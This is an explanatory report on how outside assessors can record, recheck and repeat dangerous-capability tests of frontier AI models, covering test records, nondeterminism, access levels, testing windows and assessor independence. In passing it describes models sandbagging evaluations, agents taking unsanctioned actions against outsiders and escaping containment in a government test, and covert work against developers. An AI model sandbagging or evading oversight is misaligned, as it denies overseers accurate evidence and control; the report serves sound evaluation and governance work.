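To recheck the analysis, the outsider uses the logs of what the model did to recount the successes and recalculate the result. This requires complete logs, the scoring rules and a list of excluded runs, but no access to the model. A recheck can uncover arithmetic mistakes, cheating that the testers missed, and failures caused by a broken tool. The logs cover only the runs that took place, so they can't show what the model would have done with a larger budget or better instructions.

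Repeating a test requires the same version of the model and the same harness, instructions, tools, budget and tasks. Someone also has to run the model, which usually requires the developer's cooperation if the model is unreleased.

A replication uses new materials, so the team running it needs less of the original test and more of the reasoning behind it. A team that builds a second simulated network, for example, needs to know what kind of attacker and defences the first one represented, and how hard people found it. Otherwise a different result might only mean that the second network was harder. For question sets, statistics can help predict the result of a replication. NIST, the US standards institute, has published a method for estimating a model's "generalized accuracy", roughly how well it would do on further questions of the same kind, and tried it on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks.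 The method uses results on individual questions, so it can't be applied if the record contains only an overall score.

To check that the testers followed their test plan, an auditor compares the dated plan with evidence of what they did. The auditor doesn't need to run the model or judge whether the test was good.

### What a full record contains

The record starts with the exact version of the model, because a later checkpoint with the same name may do much better. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state whether the tested version is identical to the released one and, if it isn't, to estimate how much the two versions differ in ability. They also want developers to report which safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to bypass them, and how often refusals affected the results. A version without safeguards may not be more capable. In one OpenAI report, a version with safeguards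 scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them, possibly because the training that removed refusals also damaged the model's skills.

The safest way to record the harness is to save a copy of the code, the word-for-word instructions and the tools, along with the budget and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. If the testers changed the instructions after seeing early results, they should keep a history of the changes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers record what they changed, why, and how each change affected the results. An outsider can then see whether the testers stopped improving the test when it became effective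 or when the score suited them.

The record should list the tasks and the number of attempts at each. Testers who used only part of a question set should explain how they chose it, since fifty easy questions and fifty hard ones can lead to opposite conclusions. If they compared the model with people, the record should also give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and the time, tools and pay they received. Experts who are rushed and badly paid produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

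To repeat the scoring, others need the scoring rules, the answer key and the identity of the grader. For human graders, McCaslin and colleagues ask whether the graders knew which answers came from a model and how often they disagreed. For an AI grader, they ask which model it was, what instructions it had and whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts.

Testers should list every run they excluded, explain why, and keep the logs of those runs with the others. Complete logs contain everything the model read and wrote, the output of every tool, and the time and tokens each step took.

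Finally, the record needs the pass mark and proof that the testers set it before they saw any results. They can provide that proof by publishing the mark in advance or filing it with an outside body. A sample entry that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers describes a test of laboratory troubleshooting in which a score below 60 percent, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence for one and would call for further tests. Testers may change their interpretation later, but they have to say so. Stelling and colleagues found the same problem with company safety policies, where outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a lowered standard without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

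### A specimen record

The following record describes an invented test of an invented model, Heron 3.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With safeguards off, the model completes the practice attack in fewer than 20 percent of runs |
| Model version | Checkpoint of 4 May, identical to the version released on 2 June |
| Safeguard state | Low-refusal version; input and output filters off |
| Harness | Version 2.3 of the developer's agent code, with a saved copy |
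| Instructions | Full text in the archive; four earlier drafts, with the score each produced on a separate practice network |
| Tools | Command line, Python and standard scanning software; no internet |
| Budget | 50 million tokens or 24 hours per run, whichever ends first |
| Settings | Temperature 1; the model keeps its private reasoning between steps |
| Attempts | 40 valid runs, each on a fresh copy of the network |
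| Task set | One simulated company network of 12 machines, with a saved copy |
| Human baseline | Six professional security testers, 40 paid hours each; four finished, in a median of 19 hours |
| Scoring and grader | Success means placing a given file on the control server. Software checks for the file, and two people read every successful run to look for cheating |
| Exclusions | 43 runs started; 3 excluded because the simulated network crashed |
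| Logs | Complete logs of all 43 runs |
| Pass mark | At most 3 successes in 40 valid runs; lodged with an outside assessor on 20 April |
| Result | 2 successes in 40, both genuine; the developer passes |

The pass mark is three successes in 40 runs because the test must show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model's true success rate is below 20 percent. A model with a true rate of 20 percent would succeed three times or fewer only about 3 percent of the time. Allowing a fourth success would raise that to nearly 8 percent, which is too high for 95 percent confidence.

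Now suppose the developer hands over the record without the harness, the exclusions and the pass mark. The result still looks just as solid.

Nobody can rerun the test without the harness. A second team would have to write its own agent code, and if it got 9 successes in 40, it couldn't tell whether the developer had made a mistake or its own code was better. Changing the harness made an even bigger difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

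A recheck can mislead if the record omits excluded runs. Suppose a developer excludes three runs because the network crashed and supplies logs of the other 40, in which an outsider confirms 2 successes. The model's own attacks may have caused the crashes, in which case the excluded runs could be among its best attempts. If all three would have succeeded, the count would be 5 in 43, and the developer could no longer claim with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 20 percent.

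An auditor can't check the developer's verdict if the record leaves out the pass mark. Two successes in 40 attempts may be a clear pass, or the developer may have been ready to call anything up to ten a pass. Even a perfect rerun can't settle this, because it only provides information about the model, and the auditor needs to know what the developer had decided in April.

### Outputs that vary at identical settings

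Even with a complete record, repeating a test can produce different answers. At temperature 0, a model always picks the token it rates most likely, so the same request should always produce the same answer. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that sending an open Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times.

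All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so one difference can lead to many more later in the answer.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model does an enormous number of additions for every token. Most rounding differences are too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one ranks higher.

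A tester can get different answers to the same prompt depending on how many other people are using the model. The server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software changes the order of its additions to suit the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it produces exactly the same answers. Thinking Machines found that this batching, rather than the commonly blamed unpredictable order in which a chip's processors finish and add their results, explains the variation when a model generates text.

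The researchers fixed the problem by rewriting the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. The fix makes the model slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds with the best version of the fix and 26 seconds with ordinary software. An outsider who uses a model through the developer's servers can't install the fix, and a change of chip or software version can still alter the numbers. Agent tests also vary for other reasons, such as how quickly a simulated machine responds.

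Hazard testers want to know how often the model succeeds, so they need enough runs with varying outputs and a sensible way to compare two sets of runs. Forty identical runs would contain no more information than one. Identical outputs are useful mainly for finding a fault in the harness.

Suppose an outside team reruns the Heron 3 test and gets 6 successes in 40 runs, where the developer got 2. If the true success rate was the same both times, a gap at least this large would occur about 26 percent of the time. Yet only the developer's runs meet the pass mark. The combined 8 successes in 80 runs would support the claim that the true rate is below 20 percent, but only if the two teams had agreed in advance to combine their results. The record therefore needs one more entry, written before the first run, explaining how to treat a rerun with a different result.

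### Graders, models and people that change

Updating an AI grader can change the scores it gives to the same answers. Testers should therefore record the grader's exact version, save each grade it gave, and have human experts grade a sample of the answers. In another example entry by McCaslin and colleagues, three biologists grade a random tenth of 1,920 answers. A later team with a newer grader can try it on that sample first. If the new grader agrees with the experts about as well as the old one did, a change in scores more likely comes from the tested model. AI graders can also favour answers from models in their own family, so a developer that grades its model with a related one might see the score drop when an outsider uses another company's model as the grader.

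Developers also withdraw models from service, often within a year or two. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that independent replication depends on lasting access to the same model after newer ones have replaced it. The developer can keep a copy of the weights, the safeguards and the software that ran them for reruns. It has to guard that copy as carefully as a current model, especially if the copy is a low-refusal version. If the model is gone but the logs survive, outsiders can still recheck the analysis.

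Nobody can exactly rerun a trial with human participants. People who have done the task once are no longer beginners, new participants bring different experience, and the websites available to the comparison group will have changed. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also depended on the AI models of summer 2025. Researchers can make a new trial comparable by keeping the recruitment rules, training materials, task instructions and analysis plan. They can also save each participant's anonymised results and, where possible, the work itself, so that new judges can regrade it.

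### Trade secrets and dangerous tasks

Developers may have good reasons to withhold part of a record. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that some leave out details of elicitation because they are commercially valuable or might help attackers. They recommend that developers publish as much as possible and give the full details to an independent body, which can then confirm publicly that the work followed good practice.

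Companies in other industries already show secret material to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically, rooms where assessors read documents on site, and logs of every file an assessor opens. Assessors see only what their task requires. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments that can analyse data without revealing it, might go further, but for now they require all parties to be online at the same time.

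Tasks that could help someone make a weapon need more protection, which a developer can provide by keeping the record in three tiers.

The public summary contains the claim, the pass mark and its date, the model version, the safeguard state, the budget, the number of runs, the exclusions and the result. It also includes an example task with the dangerous parts blacked out. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question about modifying a pathogen. They hide the pathogen, the trait and the procedure, but keep the question's structure, the approximate length of the hidden steps and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the set. Readers can then see that the test requires a detailed protocol rather than recall of facts.

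The restricted version adds the complete logs, the instructions, the harness, the grading rules and any methods the testers used to get round safeguards. It goes to a government institute or an auditor with the right clearance. That body should state which fields it checked and how, because "reviewed" could mean either a full recheck or a quick read.

In the third tier, a trusted body keeps the task set secret, even from the developer. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. The programme initially covers models that work with images and text, and it isn't a hazard test, but the same arrangement would suit biology tasks. The trusted body could give the same unseen tasks to every company's models for years. But a model running on the developer's servers has to receive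 the tasks there. The tasks stay secret after their first use only if the developer agrees not to store them or the body runs the model on its own machines.

### The reporting standards on offer

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, is the most detailed of the published checklists. Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, and a reader gives each one a full point, half a point or nothing. The information has to be in the developer's report, so a human baseline published elsewhere doesn't count. STREAM grades only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for a bad test if it describes the test well enough for readers to see that it is bad. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, because the model, the harness or the test may be private.

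The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says less about what a report should contain, but its Appendix 3 commits signatories to making their evaluations reproducible. The appendix also requires internal validity, meaning that the result reflects what the test set out to measure, and external validity, meaning that the result carries over to real conditions. It applies to the full assessment before release, not to the lighter tests that signatories run at intervals while they develop and sell a model. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office, which treats the information as confidential, so the public may see little of it.

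In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide, AI 800-2. NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". The International Network based its July guidance on that draft. The guidance gives practical advice on protocols and AI graders, but it leaves out tests of safeguards, trials with human participants and most of the problems specific to agents. Developers rely most on those tests once question sets are too easy for their models.

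Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, automatically logs each test, including the model's name and settings, the version of the test code, every message and tool call, the scores and the number of tokens. An outsider with the log can score the saved answers again without running the model. The log is more dependable than a description written weeks later because testers don't have to remember to record these details.

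| Standard | Tests covered | Use for repetition | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, version 1 | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Lists what a public report should contain | No criterion for complete logs |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' full assessments of systemic risk | Commits signatories to reproducible evaluations | Voluntary, and largely out of public view |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Automated benchmarks | Guidance on sound practice | Voluntary |
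| International Network guidance | Automated tests with existing question sets | History of changes to the protocol; human checks on AI graders | Omits human trials and safeguard tests |
| Inspect logs | Any test run in the software | Detailed data for a recheck, and settings for a rerun | No reasons for choosing the test, and no pass mark unless someone adds one |

These standards are fairly compatible. A developer could keep Inspect logs as its restricted record, publish a summary that follows STREAM, and use both as evidence that it has met the EU commitment. It would still need its own rules for human trials and for attacks on safeguards.

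### How published system cards score

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards, all from spring 2025, for having some of the most detailed reporting of the time. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, and the companies could dispute the results.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its version of a test called ProtocolQA, and 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. Anthropic reached at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Together, the three companies at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight, counting the best reporting on each criterion. They could therefore make much of the improvement they need by copying one another. But none of them gave an example question, full details of elicitation,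 or the results that would have changed its conclusion. The last two omissions are more serious, because they leave an outsider unable to rerun the test or tell what would have counted as failing it.

A single field in a test record, such as the question format, can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, using a format with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to find every right answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. Still, a reader who didn't know about the second format could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

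Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini outscored them on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts because they took the harder version of the test.

The sample is small and now old, and all three authors also helped to write STREAM, which appeared after the system cards it graded. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compares eight developers' reporting with the EU Code's rules on elicitation. It credits Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with describing flexible token limits in hacking tests and the results of five attempts in some tests on chemical,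 biological and similar weapons. Both details help readers judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

### Whether disclosure does harm

A full record of a hazard test could help a criminal, because it might contain a working jailbreak, a list of the steps that defeat most amateurs, and good answers to dangerous questions. Such material should therefore stay in the restricted tier. The risk of misuse doesn't justify withholding the number of runs, the exclusions or the date of the pass mark, which would hardly help anyone make a weapon. A company could also use that risk as an excuse to hide an embarrassing weakness. STREAM discourages this by accepting an omission on security grounds only if an independent body has seen the missing details and vouches for them.

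The other worry is that developers will train their models on published tasks. On ordinary benchmarks, this makes a model look more capable than it is. In a hazard test, the developer benefits from a low score, so the greater danger is that the developer will train the model to refuse or fail the published tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. Safety training could do this by accident, and a model trained on descriptions of a test may also recognise it. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example question carries much less risk than publishing a whole set. Testers can also write new tasks of the same kind and check whether the model scores about the same.

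Keeping a test private has its own drawback, because outsiders can't find its mistakes. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of simple facts or planning. A model that did well on simple facts would be much less worrying than one that did well on planning. Publishing even one redacted question would have helped a great deal in showing which of these the set tested.

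## Who outside the developer can repeat the tests, and with what access

An outsider who has the complete record of the Heron 3 test still needs access to the model to rerun it. The developer tested a low-refusal version with the filters off, which customers never get. The outsider would need that version weeks before release for the result to affect the release decision. The computing would cost only about $400 for 40 runs at AISI's average. But the outsider also needs time and skilled staff to get the harness working and read the transcripts, and the freedom to publish a result that the developer dislikes.

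Models with public weights are easier to test because anyone can download them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. METR wrote three of them without any company's involvement, all on Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. METR worked with the developer to evaluate every GPT and Claude model on the list.

An assessor who only reviews the developer's own tests can do much of the work from documents and logs. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of review a confirmatory assessment.

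### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate three things a developer can give an assessor: the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, the assessor sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers and the ability to train it further. With white-box access, the assessor can view and change all the model's internal activity. The paper combines these types of model access with information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The table adds ordinary public use below these levels and work inside the company above them.

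| Access | What the assessor gets | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The released product, with its safeguards and usage limits | Whether an ordinary user can get past the safeguards |
| AL1, black-box | Before release: checkpoints, a low-refusal version, the chain of thought, control over the filters, and basic information about training and earlier tests | Whether the model fails with good prompts and tools; whether a failure was really a refusal |
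| AL2, grey-box | Also further training on the assessor's own data, token probabilities, the filters' responses, and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | Whether training brings out a hidden ability; how close the model comes to a rare harmful answer; where the filters are weak |
| AL3, white-box | Also full internal activity, direct access to the filters, and the developer's complete test reports and transcripts | Whether internal activity suggests sandbagging; whether the developer reported its results correctly |
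| Work inside the company | Internal logs, incident records and interviews with staff | Whether the developer follows its own policy; how models behave in internal use; what the reports leave out |

The step from AL1 to AL2 matters most for claims that a model cannot do something. In AISI's contest, training on a correct example undid the sandbagging, but removing refusals did not. An assessor at AL1 gets the low-refusal version but can't train the model, so a sandbagging model could pass. Of the methods for estimating rare failures, Jones and colleagues' forecasts are possible at AL2, while Angell and colleagues' importance sampling requires AL3.

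In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that companies had at various times given outsiders parts of AL2, but that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They think it is clearly feasible for the companies to provide AL2.

Developers worry about the security risks of giving outside assessors access. An assessor could use token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and a dishonest one could use a low-refusal version in a real cyberattack. Someone who assesses several companies might also carry one company's methods to another without meaning to. Assessors can also be attacked. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can limit the damage from a leak by keeping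 the weights on its own servers and letting assessors work through a restricted interface.

Assessors also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train a model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this guarantee to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. It would let assessors keep a task set secret even when it has to run on the developer's computers.

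### How long outsiders get

Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. Most known testing windows have been shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the durations that developers and assessors have disclosed, with quotations from system cards and METR's reports. The table shows the main testing windows since late 2024.

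| Model | Release | Assessor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
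| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |

GPT-5 comes closest to the Code's figure. METR received the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before its release on 7 August, but it's unclear whether METR's access lasted until then.

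The list may contain errors, because its compiler researched it with Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked the results. Many developers disclosed no duration, so the list may not represent the industry. The dates can also overstate the working time, because an assessor who receives a model seven days before launch may not spend all seven days testing it.

Even so, AISI's planning figures suggest that these access periods were too short for thorough work. Three working days with Opus 4.6 were not enough even for automated tests with full checks, unless AISI had built everything beforehand. Four weeks would also be too short for some tests, such as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which novices worked for eight weeks.

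An assessor without enough time can decline to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, less than two weeks before release. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records this in its public list of assessments, so readers won't mistake the lack of an assessment for a favorable one.

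Longer access is of little use without enough people to examine the material. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

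Developers can reasonably object that a month of outside testing delays a release and takes up their staff's time. Charnock and colleagues add that the model may change so much in that month that the version tested is too different from the one released. A developer could give outsiders an early checkpoint for the slow work and the final version for a short rerun. Deeper access can also save some time, since token probabilities allow a precise estimate from fewer samples, but an assessor still can't read a large set of internal reports in a week.

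### Government testers

The US government made its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the agreements gave the institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AISI had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release that June and shared the results with the US institute.

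In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let both bodies test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft and CAISI also plan to develop more reproducible testing methods, with shared datasets and workflows. If several companies used the same datasets and workflows, a government tester could rerun one company's test on another's model without rebuilding the harness.

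The two institutes have had some of the deepest access of any outside testers. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with design details, known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. AISI can also test without filters. OpenAI confirms that AISI switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers in the July evaluation that led to unsanctioned actions against outsiders.

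AISI publishes many of its results, including how many runs it did and which defences its simulated networks lacked. It also published a report on its failure to contain those agents. The public sometimes learns of CAISI's findings from the companies instead. For example, OpenAI described the flaws CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, and said the CAISI team had early access to the product but did its attack testing on the released version.

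Government testers have no product to sell, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that private assessors lack. But OpenAI describes its agreements with them as voluntary, so it could give a government tester less time with its next model if the tester published embarrassing results. Governments may also keep a finding secret for security reasons, which protects the public from misuse but prevents outsiders from checking the finding.

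### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give such evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors would see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed.

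The details in the table come mainly from the announcements quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | What it may see | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
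| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records, all for that run | Sets its own priorities within the run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, approved researchers | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models; a longer assessment planned for early 2027 |
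| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal activity during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

This is deep access by earlier standards. METR can examine training records, which assessors given only the finished model never see, and Transluce can check the quality of OpenAI's tests instead of just accepting their scores. But none of the four assignments is to rerun OpenAI's tests of biological or hacking ability. The programme fills a gap in tests of what models tend to do, and leaves reruns of the ability tests mostly to the government institutes and separate arrangements with outside testers.

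In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee couldn't report a concealed test result to Apollo without the company's knowledge.

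According to thezvi, OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. All three consider the new terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors.

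OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

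That reply is a fair defence of a pilot programme, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the promise, because an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking permission. The assignments are also narrower than what OpenAI had asked for in September, when it wanted assessors to check whether its teams had followed the conditions of a safety case, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. thezvi judges that none of the four November assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

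### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic announced its own arrangement, with the outside evaluator METR, on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

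Anthropic divides outside assessors into three tiers. METR is the only assessor in the highest tier. Assessors in the middle tier get less access, but like METR they can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Its work is the closest of any assessor's to the biological hazards in SB 1047, but it has some of the weakest publication rights. Anthropic said it would consider expanding those rights after the review.

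This gives METR access much closer to an employee's than anything OpenAI has offered. Anthropic compares it to banking supervision, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But banks can't choose or dismiss their inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement. METR also has an interest in keeping access that no other assessor has.

### Payment, confidentiality and control over publication

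A report should disclose who paid the assessor, what the assessor had to keep secret and who could change the text. Readers can check these terms to help judge the assessor's independence, which nobody can observe directly.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, so it can't lose a fee by reporting bad news. But it depends on large donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Few organisations can fund themselves this way, so if every assessor had to work unpaid, there would be too few to test every model. Companies pay their financial auditors, and professional standards limit the resulting conflict of interest. AI assessment has no comparable profession yet, so payment by the developer is a stronger reason for doubt than it is in financial auditing.

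Assessors that refuse money can still have conflicts of interest. METR uses large amounts of free tokens from AI companies and needs their permission to test unreleased models. Assessors can also have other business interests. According to a report in The Information, relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's assignment still resembles contract work for OpenAI, though the refusal might suggest independence.

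Confidentiality agreements make deep access possible, because a developer won't show its training methods or working jailbreaks to someone who is free to disclose them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But these agreements can also hide bad test conditions. If an assessor can't say that it had only three days and no low-refusal version of the model, its result will look stronger than it is. The agreement should therefore let the assessor disclose how much access it had and what it could not examine.

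Publication terms vary most. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies whether evaluators could publish without approval, publish after a company review, or rely on the company to publish for them. METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both state at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR kept editorial control of its first Frontier Risk Report, but each of the four companies covered could decide which of its private evidence METR disclosed. Anthropic has now given up any veto over METR's findings.

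Companies have good reasons to read a report before publication, since they can correct factual errors and fix a weakness before attackers learn about it. OpenAI's September principles give developers time to do so. But a company with a veto can suppress the worst findings without readers knowing. Even if it never uses the veto, the assessor may soften the text to get approval.

A better rule limits redactions to stated reasons and lets the assessor describe their effect. OpenAI accepted much of this for Apollo. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so,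 though readers might not learn what OpenAI refused to confirm.

Readers may also be unable to see evidence that a report summarises rather than redacts. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk and judged the redactions justified on balance. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the section relied substantially on internal tests and surveys that Anthropic had only summarised. The public could therefore read the whole section without being able to check it.

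### Whether companies act on outside findings

An outside test can improve safety only if someone acts on the results. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies do. It extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports by governments, universities and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026.

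The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or restricted access, that the developer had publicly attributed to the finding.

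The 86 percent of serious findings with no documented response may include flaws that companies fixed quietly, or announced fixing without crediting the evaluator. Companies may have good reasons not to describe a fix in detail, especially when older versions of a model remain in use. But if nobody outside the company can tell whether it fixed a problem, the outside test provides little assurance about the current model. Companies could remedy this with little effort by publishing a list of outside findings with the action taken on each, and letting the original assessor rerun the test after the fix.

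The study found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one case involved binding action. The researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of industries such as drugs, energy and transport.

Developers' written policies contain few commitments that outsiders can hold them to. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies against 65 criteria, and overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Independent checks were especially weak even inside the companies, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. The policies also use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, so an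 assessor who repeats a test and gets a worse result often can't point to anything the company has committed to do in response.

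## What happened when tests were repeated

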